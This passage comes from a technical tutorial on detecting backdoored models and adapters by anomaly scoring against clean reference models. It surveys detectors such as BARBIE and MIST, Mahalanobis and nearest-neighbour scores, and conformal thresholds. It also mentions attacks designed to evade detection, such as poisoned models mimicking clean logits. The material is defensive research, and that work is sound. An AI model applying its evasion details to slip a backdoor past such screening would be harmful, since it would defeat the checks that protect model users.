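The simplest rule flags any candidate with a feature value outside the range found among the clean reference models. This produces many false alarms. On any one feature, a new clean adapter has a 2 in 61 chance, or 3.3%, of falling outside the range of the firm's 60 fitting adapters. With 20 unrelated features, the rule would flag about 49% of new clean adapters.

The firm therefore needs wider limits. It can express each feature as a number of standard deviations from the clean average, ignore the sign, and use the largest of the 20 numbers as the anomaly score. This score keeps rising as a candidate moves away from the clean models, whereas the scores from the Isolation Forest and the One-Class SVM level off.

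In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses standard deviations in this way on small language models. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each of about 49,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The raw measurements are not very informative, because even two unrelated clean models rank the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore converts each measurement into standard deviations above the average of a few clean models and looks for the token that stands out most.

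When the clean candidates came from a different training recipe, this rule flagged two of the six. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models, the rule flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor.

### BARBIE: ranges for competing classes

BARBIE, Zhang and colleagues' detector, measures how an image classifier's classes compete and checks those measurements against limits. It splits the network at a middle layer, whose activations form the image's internal representation. The later layers, or tail, turn that representation into a class.

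Suppose one representation leads the tail to answer "cat" and another leads it to answer "dog". BARBIE mixes them and finds the smallest share of the dog representation that changes the answer to "dog". For classes b and k, this relative competition score is

RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which tail((1 − β)v_b + βv_k) = k.

A high score means that a large share of class k must be mixed into class b before the answer changes. A score of 0.17 means that only 17% is enough.

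Backdoors can raise or lower the scores. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with real pictures and, for the backdoored models, real triggers. In a clean model, the two classes they examined averaged 0.52 and 0.44. The class involved in the backdoor averaged 0.65 when the trigger worked on pictures of any class, 0.32 when it worked on only one class, and 0.17 when every picture had its own trigger. A detector therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit.

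A defender doesn't have the trigger and may not have any pictures. BARBIE instead works backwards from the tail, adjusting the numbers in a representation until the tail gives the chosen answer. It does this in two ways for each class k:

- The *ordinary* representation minimises L(v, k), the tail's error when the right answer is k.
- The *isolated* representation minimises L(v, k) − (α/(m − 1)) Σ L(v, j), where the sum covers the other m − 1 classes. The subtracted term penalises any confidence in those classes, which should bring out the backdoor's contribution to its target class.

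The final scores compare the isolated representation of one class with the ordinary representation of another. When Zhang and colleagues used only ordinary representations, the average true positive rate fell to 64% on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 92% or higher on the other two datasets.

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs and so 90 scores. BARBIE also uses each class's averages, the differences between those averages, and statistics of the whole set of scores, such as its standard deviation and skewness, for a total of about 127 indicators.

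### How BARBIE widens its limits

Zhang and colleagues took the lowest and highest value of each indicator from 60 clean models per dataset, then widened the limits. An indicator that varies more among clean models gets a larger weight:

wᵢ = ω_max × (eᵢ + e′) / (e_max + e′), with eᵢ = ln(sᵢ / s_min).

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of indicator i, s_min is the smallest standard deviation among the indicators, and e′ is the second-smallest value of e. The most variable indicator gets the full weight, ω_max.

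For positive values, the published formula multiplies the upper limit by wᵢ and divides the lower limit by it. Zhang and colleagues can't have run exactly this formula, because they set ω_max at 1 or less on all four main datasets, and multiplying an upper limit by 0.35 would lower it. A factor of 1 + wᵢ would fit their description and results. With wᵢ = 0.5, that factor would change limits of 0.40 and 0.60 to about 0.27 and 0.90.

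Widening removed most of the false alarms:

| Dataset | ω_max | False positive rate without widening | With widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 21.83% | 2.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 19.56% | 3.65% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 0.35 | 16.00% | 3.57% |
| Traffic signs | 0.45 | 22.14% | 0.29% |

Without widening, the rates are about what five to eight unrelated indicators would produce, so BARBIE's many indicators must overlap heavily. With widening, each dataset has the same false positive rate for every attack because the limits come from clean models.

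The true positive rates, averaged over the attacks of each type and the four datasets, were:

| Type of attack | Average true positive rate | Lowest for any attack and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger works on pictures of any class | 98.9% | 91.4% |
| Trigger works on one class only | 95.9% | 84.0% |
| Each picture has its own trigger | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Clean-label (no mislabelled training pictures) | 99.6% | 96.8% |

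Widening accounts for at least some of the misses, since without it the detector caught at least 94.9% of the models under every attack. The detector also caught nearly all models under two attacks designed to evade it, one that made triggered pictures resemble clean ones inside the network and one that made them as varied as possible.

The weak point is ω_max, because Zhang and colleagues don't explain how a defender should choose it. They do explain that a low setting raises the false positive rate and a high one lowers the true positive rate. Besides the values in the table, they used 0.15 for vision transformers and 1.25 for a dataset with 200 classes. A defender with spare clean models could raise ω_max until few of them are flagged, but would need backdoored models to measure the effect on detection.

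BARBIE's lead over the two-class version of MNTD is also uncertain. In nearly every row of the results, MNTD's true and false positive rates add up to almost exactly 100%. The reported false positive rate may therefore be the share of backdoored models that MNTD missed.

### Mahalanobis distance

Separate limits on each feature can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the earlier PCA example, two features have a correlation of 0.95, so the backdoored adapter is unusual in being at +1 standard deviation on one and −1 on the other, yet it passes any sensible limit on either.

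Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the candidate's feature vector and μ is the average clean vector. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two scaled features x and y with correlation r, this becomes

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

For the backdoored adapter at (1, −1), D² is 3.9/0.0975 = 40, so the distance is 6.3. An adapter at (1, 1), which follows the usual pattern, has a distance of 1.0.

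Neither kind of score is better for every backdoor. The next table assumes that the firm's 20 features follow bell curves, are unrelated except where stated, and have known averages and covariances. Both thresholds flag 5% of new clean adapters. Separate limits flag an adapter if any feature is more than about 3.02 standard deviations from its average.

| Effect of the backdoor | Caught by separate limits | Caught by Mahalanobis distance |
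|---|---|---|
| Puts one feature 4 standard deviations from average | 100% | 70% |
| Puts one feature 3 standard deviations from average | 5% | 26% |
| Raises all 20 features by 1 standard deviation | 36% | 78% |
| Puts two features with a correlation of 0.95 at +1 and −1 | about 5% | 100% |

Separate limits are best for detecting one large shift. Mahalanobis distance is better for detecting many small shifts and broken correlations, but the firm has to estimate the covariances from its 60 adapters, which makes the score less reliable.

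Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, use Mahalanobis distance to check updates to a trusted image classifier. Their detector, MIST, works as follows:

1. Split the trusted training data in half, train a network on one half, and fine-tune it on the other. Do this 15 times with different splits to get 15 clean updates.
2. Run each network before and after its update on clean test pictures. For each class that the network predicts, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer.
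3. Measure how much each class's histogram changed. Ten classes give ten numbers per update.
4. Do the same for the suspect update and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the 15 clean ones.

The traffic-sign task has 43 classes, so 15 updates are far too few to estimate all the covariances directly. Pasini and colleagues therefore use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one. They set the threshold from a theoretical distribution, without using any backdoored models.

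The tests covered eight attacks on four datasets, with ten backdoored models for each combination and ten clean models for each dataset, apparently reused across attacks. MIST caught 286 of the 320 backdoored models and flagged none of the 40 clean ones. It caught every backdoored traffic-sign model but only 57 of the 80 backdoored models for face pictures. Preliminary tests had shown that adding other layers made detection worse, which a defender with only clean models couldn't have checked.

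False alarms appeared when Pasini and colleagues fine-tuned the models once more on clean data before testing them. MIST then flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, while still catching 297 of the 320 backdoored ones. (The published table's column headings seem to be in the wrong order, so these counts follow the order that fits the reported accuracies.)

MIST needs a trusted earlier version of the model and its training data. The firm has a base model to compare each adapter with, but it doesn't have comparable training data for adapters from a public hub.

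### Density: one group or several

Mahalanobis distance works poorly when the clean models form separate groups. If half the clean adapters cluster around (0, 10) and half around (10, 0), their average is (5, 5). A candidate there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, although no clean adapter is near it.

A Gaussian mixture can describe several groups. It estimates the density of clean models at a point x as

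p(x) = Σ ωᵢ N(x; μᵢ, Σᵢ).

Each N is a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix, and the weights ωᵢ add up to 1. The anomaly score is −ln p(x), so a candidate in a low-density region scores high. With only one component, the score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so it ranks candidates in the same order as Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose each group in the example has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The candidate at (5, 5) is then about 7.1 standard deviations from both centres, and its score is about 24 points higher than the score of an adapter at either centre.

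### The face-recognition study

Unnervik and Marcel fitted a Gaussian mixture to weights from 18 clean face-recognition networks. They used one of the last layers, whose weights form a matrix of 512 rows and 1,792 columns. They treated each column as a separate vector of 512 numbers, so each network supplied 1,792 vectors instead of a single feature vector. PCA reduced the resulting 32,256 vectors to 76 numbers each while keeping 95% of the variation. They repeated the analysis with rows instead of columns.

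The detector scores a network by multiplying the densities of all its vectors, as if they were independent. This is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so many small oddities can together produce a high anomaly score. If every vector's log density were 0.01 lower, the score would rise by about 18.

Unnervik and Marcel chose the number of components using a standard measure that balances good fit against complexity. Of 12 options between 1 and 3,000, the best were 1,792 for the columns and 512 for the rows, which match the numbers of columns and rows in one network. They take this as a sign that training with different seeds leads to similar weights.

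A simpler explanation is that every network, clean or backdoored, started from the same pretrained weights. If each column stays close to its starting point, the 18 copies of that column form a small cluster, and the mixture needs one component per cluster. The detector would then check whether each column has moved further than clean fine-tuning normally moves it. This test is reasonable for fine-tuned models but might not work for networks trained from different random starts.

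Each backdoor in the test let one person pass as one other person by showing the trigger. The trigger's design varied across half of the backdoored networks, and its position varied across the other half. The AUC of 100% mentioned earlier held for both halves, whether rows or columns were used. The study set no threshold, so it gives no false positive rate.

Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier. Fine-tuning changed only the last layers, so the backdoor had to be in or next to the layer that the detector examined. Unnervik and Marcel acknowledge that a real defender wouldn't know which layer to choose. The training procedure also gave extra weight to the faces of the impostor and the victim. Clean networks have no such pair and were presumably trained without the extra weighting, so the detector may have partly responded to the weighting.

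Unnervik's doctoral thesis (2024) includes the method and adds another, model pairing, which detects a backdoor when someone activates it in a deployed model.

### Distance to individual clean models

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a candidate to the most similar clean model. It doesn't require estimating an average or covariance matrix, or choosing a number of groups. The candidate at (5, 5) is far from every adapter in both groups, so it scores high. With the clean values −1.1, 0.3 and 0.5 from earlier, a new value of 3 scores 2.5 and a value of 90 scores 89.5.

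One backdoored reference can spoil this score, because a candidate with the same backdoor may be very close to it. The distance to the k-th nearest reference is safer. If 3 of the 60 references share a backdoor, those three alone can't make the distance to the fourth-nearest reference small.

With many features, ordinary variation can hide a backdoor. Two clean adapters with 20 unrelated, scaled features are typically about 6.3 apart. If a backdoor puts one feature of an adapter 4 standard deviations from average, that adapter's typical distance from a clean one rises only to about 7.4.

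### The mystery-shopping study

Berta and colleagues also compare a candidate with individual clean models, but they use the median of its distances to all 14 clean references. The median is a good choice because the consumer protection authority trains every reference by the same instructions, so they should form one group. If the references formed two equal groups, even a normal candidate could be far from half of them.

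The authority is looking for semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a kind of picture instead of a pattern added to a picture. For example, a model that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles might classify pictures of fruit as horses. Berta and colleagues made such backdoors by adding pictures from an unrelated category to one class of the training data.

They measure the distance between two models from their outputs on the same pictures. For each picture, they take the two models' logits, the final numbers for each class before conversion to probabilities, and calculate the cosine distance

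1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

Cosine distance depends on the relative sizes of the logits, not their overall size. The distance between logits of (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) is 0, while the distance between (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) is 0.53.

The distance between the two models is the standard deviation of their distances on the individual pictures. A backdoor may affect only a few pictures, which can raise the standard deviation more than the average. For example, if two models are 0.10 apart on each of 100 pictures, the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is zero. If a backdoor raises the distance to 0.60 on five of the pictures, the average rises to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.11.

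The authority can also ask the provider, the company that trains the model, to use adversarial training. At each step, this method slightly alters every training picture in the way that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the result. In the experiment below, no colour value could change by more than 4/255 of its full range. Berta and colleagues found that clean and poisoned models were generally easier to tell apart after this training, but they have no theoretical explanation for this.

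Each test covered 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. Each model was classified using a threshold set from the other 27, and the table shows how many of the 28 were classified correctly.

| Pictures used to compare models | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
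| Test pictures altered to cause errors | 26 | 28 | 24 | 28 |
| Pictures generated from the model | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Training pictures | 25 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| Random noise | 25 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

These tests are small. The perfect scores are also probably somewhat inflated, because Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after trying 100 combinations of pictures, distance measures and averaging methods, partly on the same models.

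The generated pictures did better against a provider who knew about the detector. Such a provider can train a poisoned model to copy a clean model's logits on ordinary pictures, which makes the two models look alike on the test set. To counter this, the authority generates pictures that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from that class's normal members. For a model with a fruit backdoor in its horse class, this method produced fruit-like pictures.

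Berta and colleagues then tested 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of which used this evasion. With 28 reference models, average accuracy was about 84% using the generated pictures and about 70% using ordinary test pictures. With 180 reference models, the figures were 86% and 74%.

The method is only partly one-class because Berta and colleagues use poisoned models as well as clean ones to set the threshold. They choose the value that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An authority could set the threshold from clean models alone, but these results don't show how well that would work.

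A high score also doesn't prove that the provider added a backdoor. Training for fewer epochs than agreed could raise the score too, although Berta and colleagues point out that the authority would probably want to know about that as well.

### Choosing a score

None of these studies compares all the scores on the same models, so the table below is based mainly on how each score works. The firm should choose a score before it sees any test results.

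For 60 adapters and 20 features, a separate limit for each feature is a sensible start because the firm can see which feature caused a flag. Adding Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage would help detect unusual combinations. If the firm uses both, it should allow each about half of the false alarms it can tolerate. If the adapters clearly form groups, a nearest-neighbour score is a better addition than Mahalanobis distance.

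| Score | Clean models needed | With many features | If clean models form groups | Explaining a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | A few dozen, though more give finer scores | Weakens a signal in one feature | May accept empty areas between groups | Hard, because the score averages many random cuts |
| One-Class SVM | A few dozen | Weakens a signal in one feature, and the width is hard to set | Can follow the groups if the width is small enough | Hard, because the score combines many similarities |
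| Separate limits | A few dozen | Needs wider limits as features are added | May accept empty areas between groups | Easy: name the feature and how far out it is |
| Mahalanobis distance | Several times the number of features, or fewer with shrinkage | Becomes unreliable without shrinkage | May accept the empty middle | Moderate: show which features or combinations are unusual |
| Gaussian mixture | Several times the number of features in each group | Needs the most data | Works well if the number of groups is right | Moderate: show the closest group and the distance from it |
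| Nearest neighbour | A few dozen, with several in each group | Weakens a signal in one feature | Works well | Easy: show the most similar clean models |

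## Setting the threshold

An anomaly score ranks adapters from most normal to most unusual. To act on the ranking, the firm needs a cut-off and should know how often that cut-off will flag a clean adapter. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that raw scores don't show this error rate, so people often choose a threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot.

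### Why the fitting models are a poor guide

A threshold that 3 of the 60 fitting adapters exceed is too low to give a 5% false positive rate on new adapters, because the detector was fitted to those 60.

The effect can be large with Mahalanobis distance. If the 20 features follow bell curves and the firm estimates all the covariances from its 60 adapters without shrinkage, the squared distance averages 19.7 for the fitting adapters but 31.6 for new clean ones. A threshold that only 5% of the fitting adapters exceed would then flag more than half of the new clean adapters. With a nearest-neighbour score, the comparison is meaningless unless the firm excludes self-matches, because each fitting adapter is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero.

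The contamination and ν settings have the same flaw, because both describe only the models used to fit the detector. Their library defaults are conventions that aren't based on how many false alarms the firm can handle.

### The held-out rule

The firm should use the 40 calibration adapters, which played no part in the fitting. With n calibration scores and a target rate of α, the rule is to flag any candidate that scores above the k-th smallest calibration score, where

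k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 40 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 38.95, so k is 39. The threshold is therefore the second-highest calibration score.

The reasoning does not depend on the shape of the score distribution. If a clean candidate is the same kind of adapter as the 40 used for calibration, its score is equally likely to take any of the 41 places when ranked with theirs. The rule flags it only if it takes one of the top two places, so the expected false positive rate is 2/41, or 4.9%. Under the rougher rule of letting two of the 40 scores lie above the line, the expected rate is between 4.9% and 7.3%, depending on where the firm draws the line between the second- and third-highest scores.

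Here, "the same kind of adapter" means that the calibration adapters and a clean candidate are exchangeable, that is, shuffling them would not change the probability of any possible set of results. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but this condition may well fail when a firm trains its own calibration adapters and then screens strangers' adapters from a hub.

The firm must also fix its scoring rule before it scores either group. It can still refit an Isolation Forest with each candidate added, provided that it treats each calibration adapter in the same way. A badly chosen set of fitting adapters makes the detector miss more backdoors, but the expected false positive rate is still guaranteed to be 4.9%.

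### The rate the firm actually gets

The 4.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn, but the firm has only one. If its 40 adapters happen to include few unusual ones, the threshold will be too low for every candidate the firm screens.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use an earlier result to describe this variation. When scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the false positive rate from a random calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the firm, this is Beta(2, 39).

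The rate exceeds 10% whenever at most one of the 40 calibration adapters falls among the most unusual tenth of clean adapters. The chance of that is

0.9⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹ = 0.08,

so about 8% of calibrations give a false positive rate more than twice the intended one. A larger calibration set hardly changes the average but makes such accidents much rarer:

| Calibration models | Threshold for a 5% target | Average rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
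|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 14% |
| 40 | Second-highest | 4.9% | 8% |
| 100 | Fifth-highest | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 200 | Tenth-highest | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Lower target false-positive rates are harder to achieve accurately. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the actual rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration models and α is the target rate, so a 1% target needs about five times as many calibration models as a 5% target for the same relative precision. They note that even with 1,600 calibration models, a 1% target can quite possibly produce a rate above 1.5%.

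Forty adapters are too few for a firm to be 90% confident that its true false-positive rate is no higher than 5%. Even at the strictest threshold available, the highest calibration score, the true rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. With 45 adapters, that probability falls just below 10%.

### Conformal p-values

The same comparison can give each candidate a number instead of a yes or no. The conformal p-value of a candidate with score s is

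p = (1 + the number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

A candidate that scores above all but one of the 40 calibration adapters has a p-value of 2/41, or 0.049. If a candidate is clean and exchangeable with the calibration adapters, the chance that its p-value is α or less is at most α. Flagging every candidate with a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore the same as applying the held-out rule. The probability that a candidate is clean also depends on how common compromised adapters are, so it isn't the same as the p-value.

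With n calibration models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The firm has 40, so its minimum is 1/41, or 2.4%. An adapter that scores slightly above the highest calibration score and one that scores a hundred times higher both get 2.4%. To flag anything at a 1% false-positive rate, the firm needs at least 99 calibration models. Even then, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the true false-positive rate exceeds 2% in about 14% of calibrations.

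Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that account for the risk of an unlucky calibration set. With a chosen confidence, such as 90%, these p-values are valid at every cut-off at once for the calibration set the firm actually has. But a small set limits how low they can go. In their main version, the smallest adjusted p-value is 1 − 0.1^(2/n), which is about 11% for 40 adapters, so the firm couldn't flag anything at 5% or even 10%. It would need 90 calibration adapters before a 5% rule could flag a single candidate.

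Hennhöfer and colleagues' software can produce p-values below the floor by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and computing the p-values from that curve. They warn that this variant isn't conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee.

### A conformal threshold for backdoored classifiers

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) applied the idea to image classifiers in *CBD*. They take one picture from each class, add random noise to it 1,024 times, and record how often the classifier picks each class. They average each class's share over the pictures and use the largest average as the score. In a clean classifier with ten classes, the score tends to be near one tenth. A backdoor raises the score if adding noise to ordinary pictures often makes the classifier pick the attacker's target class.

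The calibration scores come from up to 100 clean shadow models, which Xiang and colleagues trained on a small set of pictures. These models are less well trained than real candidates, so the two groups aren't exchangeable. Xiang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that, at any cut-off, a shadow model is at least as likely as a clean candidate to score above it. The false positive rate can then be lower than calculated but not higher. Their measurements on four datasets support the assumption.

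The formula in *CBD* always gives a p-value 1/(n + 1) lower than the one above, so the p-value can reach zero. The difference matters when the calibration set is small. With 40 calibration scores and a 5% setting, the *CBD* formula would flag anything above the third-highest score. The expected false positive rate would then be 3/41, or 7.3%, if the groups were exchangeable. The false-positive theorem in *CBD* allows for this, but someone who took the 5% setting as the false positive rate would be misled.

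Xiang and colleagues also tried discarding the highest scores in the calibration set, because a few poorly trained shadow models had scored very high. The table gives results for three datasets, with each detection rate averaged over three kinds of trigger.

| Calibration scores discarded | Backdoored models caught | False positives, traffic signs and house numbers | False positives, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
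| None | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 10% | 86% | 0% | 20% |
| Top 20% | 89% | 0% | 25% |

The nominal false positive rate was 5% throughout. The CIFAR-10 figures probably come from only 20 clean models, but they are unsurprising given the theory in *CBD*. For a large calibration set, that theory limits the false positive rate to about 14.5% after discarding 10% of the scores and 24% after discarding 20%. Discarding high calibration scores has much the same effect as choosing a higher false positive rate. A firm should remove an adapter from the calibration set only when it has evidence other than a high score that something is wrong with the adapter.

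### Screening 1,000 candidates

Suppose 10 of the firm's 1,000 candidates are compromised and the detector catches 80% of them. At a false positive rate of 4.9%, the firm gets 8 correct flags and about 48 false alarms, so one flag in seven is correct. Raising the threshold to the highest calibration score halves the false alarms to about 24, but the detector may then catch fewer than 8 of the compromised adapters. If the firm had one of the unlucky 8% of calibration sets, it would get at least 99 false alarms at the original threshold.

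The firm may care less about the share of clean adapters it flags than about the share of its flags that are wrong. The average of that share is called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to control it. To keep the rate at or below q among m candidates:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most (k/m) × q.
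3. Flag the k candidates with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

The conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every candidate looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works under this dependence, on average over calibration sets. If all 1,000 candidates were clean, the procedure at a 10% setting would flag any adapters in at most 10% of screens, whereas the held-out rule would flag an average of about 49 per screen.

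With only 40 calibration adapters, however, the procedure is nearly useless to the firm. At q = 10%, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most k/10,000. No p-value can be below 1/41, so k must be at least 244. The procedure therefore flags nothing unless at least 244 candidates score above all 40 calibration adapters, or at least 488 score above at least 39 of the 40, and so on. In the example, about 24 clean adapters would score above all 40 by chance, so even if all 10 compromised adapters did too, the total would be only about 34.

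Splitting the candidates into smaller batches doesn't help, because about a quarter of each batch would still have to reach the floor. In a batch of four, one adapter is enough, but the firm would then have 250 batches and would get as many false alarms as if it had flagged every adapter above the highest calibration score.

More calibration adapters would help. If 8 compromised adapters scored above every calibration adapter, the procedure would start to flag those 8 once there were around 1,100 calibration adapters, typically along with one clean adapter. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studies the same procedure and observes that it becomes more like the ordinary version, which uses exact p-values, as the calibration sample grows and the number of candidates stays fixed. The firm is in the opposite position, with 25 candidates for every calibration adapter. Hennhöfer and colleagues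 used 1,000 calibration points on a benchmark unrelated to machine-learning models. They caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of their flags were wrong, against a target of 20%.

The firm might settle for knowing whether the batch contains any compromised adapters. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one test, would be a mistake here because it assumes the p-values are independent, which these are not. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three candidates for every calibration model, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. Their formula, which is exact only for large samples, gives about 37% for the firm's ratio of 25 to 1. They also provide a correction.

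### Using every clean model for calibration

Keeping 40 adapters for calibration leaves only 60 for fitting, whereas leave-one-out calibration uses all 100 for both. The firm fits the detector to 99 adapters and scores the one left out, doing this once for each of the 100. It then fits the detector to all 100, scores the candidates, and compares them with the 100 left-out scores. The smallest possible p-value falls from 2.4% to just under 1%.

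Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) tested this in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*. On four small datasets, none of them about machine-learning models, they fitted Isolation Forests and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. The share of anomalies they caught was:

| Dataset | Separate calibration set | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| WBC | 3% | 44% |
| Ionosphere | 0.1% | 2% |
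| WDBC | 23% | 33% |
| Breast | 22% | 57% |

The average share of wrong flags stayed below 10% on all four. The gain came at least partly from the lower minimum p-value, which makes the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold easier to meet. That would still not be enough for the firm's screen, where 100 candidates would have to score above all 100 left-out scores.

Leave-one-out calibration assumes that removing one adapter barely changes the detector. The left-out scores come from 100 slightly different detectors and the candidates' scores come from another, so the exact argument about 41 equally likely places no longer applies. The error is probably small for a forest with many trees, but it can be large. Hennhöfer and Preisach tried a related method that used a different detector and resampled the data at random instead of leaving out one point at a time. On one dataset, 19% of the flags were wrong,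 against a target of 10%. The share fell to 8% when they scored each calibration point and the candidate with the same resampled detectors before comparing them. The firm can do the equivalent by keeping all 100 leave-one-out detectors, which is practical because the method fits in under a second.

When the firm leaves out a model, it should also leave out all of that model's near copies, because a copy that stays in the fitting set would make the left-out model's score too low.

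### Thresholds that assume a shape

A rule based on the median absolute deviation needs few calibration scores. The firm finds the median score, measures how far each score is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying the result by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. The firm then flags anything more than, say, three of these units above the median. A few backdoored adapters in the calibration set can hardly move this threshold, though they can move the held-out one.

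The three-unit rule's weakness is that it assumes scores follow a bell curve. If they do, it flags 0.13% of clean adapters, or about one in the firm's screen. But anomaly scores often have a long upper tail. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which scores become steadily rarer above the minimum, the same rule flags 5.9%, or about 58 adapters. Forty scores may be enough to reveal such a large difference in shape, but they are too few to confirm a rate of 0.13%.

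Extreme-value methods model only the upper tail. The firm picks a fairly high score u and fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which calibration scores exceed it. The estimated chance that a clean adapter scores above s is then

ζ × (1 + ξ(s − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where ζ is the share of scores above u, β sets the scale of the tail, and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. The formula can give probabilities far below 1/41, so the firm could in principle set a 1% threshold with 40 adapters.

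Suppose that 8 of the 40 scores exceed u = 5 and that β is 1. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 7.0 if ξ is −0.3, 8.0 if ξ is zero and 9.9 if ξ is 0.3. Eight values are too few to tell which ξ is right, since its usual standard error would be about 0.35. If the firm chose 8.0 and the true ξ was 0.3, its false positive rate would be 2.4%. The method also assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the highest observed score, which can't be checked with the calibration data. It makes more sense for scores that keep rising, such as Mahalanobis distance, than for Isolation Forest scores, which level off.

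### Thresholds set with planted backdoors

A builder can also plant backdoors in some models and choose the threshold that best separates them from clean ones. Berta and colleagues set their mystery-shopping threshold this way, by maximising Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

J gives the two rates equal weight, however rare compromised models are. Suppose one threshold catches 95% of compromised adapters with 10% false positives and another catches 80% with 1%. J is 0.85 for the first and 0.79 for the second, so the builder picks the first. Among 1,000 candidates with 10 compromised, the first threshold gives 9 or 10 correct flags and 99 false ones, while the second gives 8 correct and about 10 false. At this base rate, maximising J treats one missed backdoor as 99 times as bad as one false alarm. Some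 firms would accept that weighting, but they should choose it deliberately. Berta and colleagues say the authority could replace J with a measure that suits its own preferences.

The threshold also depends on which backdoors the builder planted. If all clean models score below 4 and all models with planted backdoors score above 10, every threshold in between has a J of 1. Berta and colleagues take the midpoint in such cases, which here is 7. A model with a subtler backdoor that scores 6 would pass, although it scores higher than every clean model and the held-out rule would flag it.

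A threshold tuned on one set of models may not carry over to others, even within the same experiment. When Zhang and colleagues compared BARBIE with other detectors, the published thresholds for those detectors performed extremely poorly on the models in the comparison. They reset the thresholds for six of the detectors using 30% of the clean and backdoored models, aiming to catch as many backdoors as possible while keeping false positives under 5%. On the remaining models, the false positive rate reached 11.43% in one test. Choosing the threshold that works best on one set of models tends to make the false positive rate look lower than it will be on the next set.

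The firm should therefore save its planted backdoors for the test, where they show what the threshold misses.

### Ranking for review

Sometimes the firm can't justify any cut-off, because it has too few calibration adapters for the false-positive rate it wants or good reason to think that they differ from the candidates. It can still rank the 1,000 candidates by anomaly score and investigate the highest-scoring ones first. If it has the time and money to run trigger inversion on 30 adapters, it investigates the top 30. This approach assumes only that compromised adapters tend to score higher than clean ones, and it gives no guarantee about false positives.

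Candidates should be sorted by raw score instead of p-value. In the example, about 34 candidates could share the lowest p-value of 1/41, and p-values alone wouldn't show which 30 to examine first.

The firm also shouldn't add adapters that pass the review to its calibration set. It reviewed them because their scores were high, so adding them would raise the next threshold and let more backdoors through. To enlarge the set without this bias, it would have to review candidates picked at random. It also shouldn't describe the other 970 adapters as cleared, since it stopped at the 30 highest scores only because of its budget.

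## When there are few clean models

With a small calibration set, the firm can set only a coarse threshold, since no p-value can fall below 1/41. A small fitting set instead makes the detector's estimate of a normal adapter inaccurate. Calibration hides this error, because the firm can still find a threshold that flags about 5% of clean adapters. But the scores partly reflect which 60 adapters the firm happened to collect, so backdoored adapters are harder to tell from clean ones.

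### What estimation error does to detection

The effect is easiest to calculate for Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the 20 features follow bell curves. If the firm knew their true averages and covariances, 95% of clean adapters would have a squared distance below 31.4. Instead, it has to estimate 20 averages and 210 variances and covariances from 60 adapters. With p features and n fitting adapters, the cut-off that a new clean adapter exceeds 5% of the time is

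p(n² − 1) / (n(n − p)) × F,

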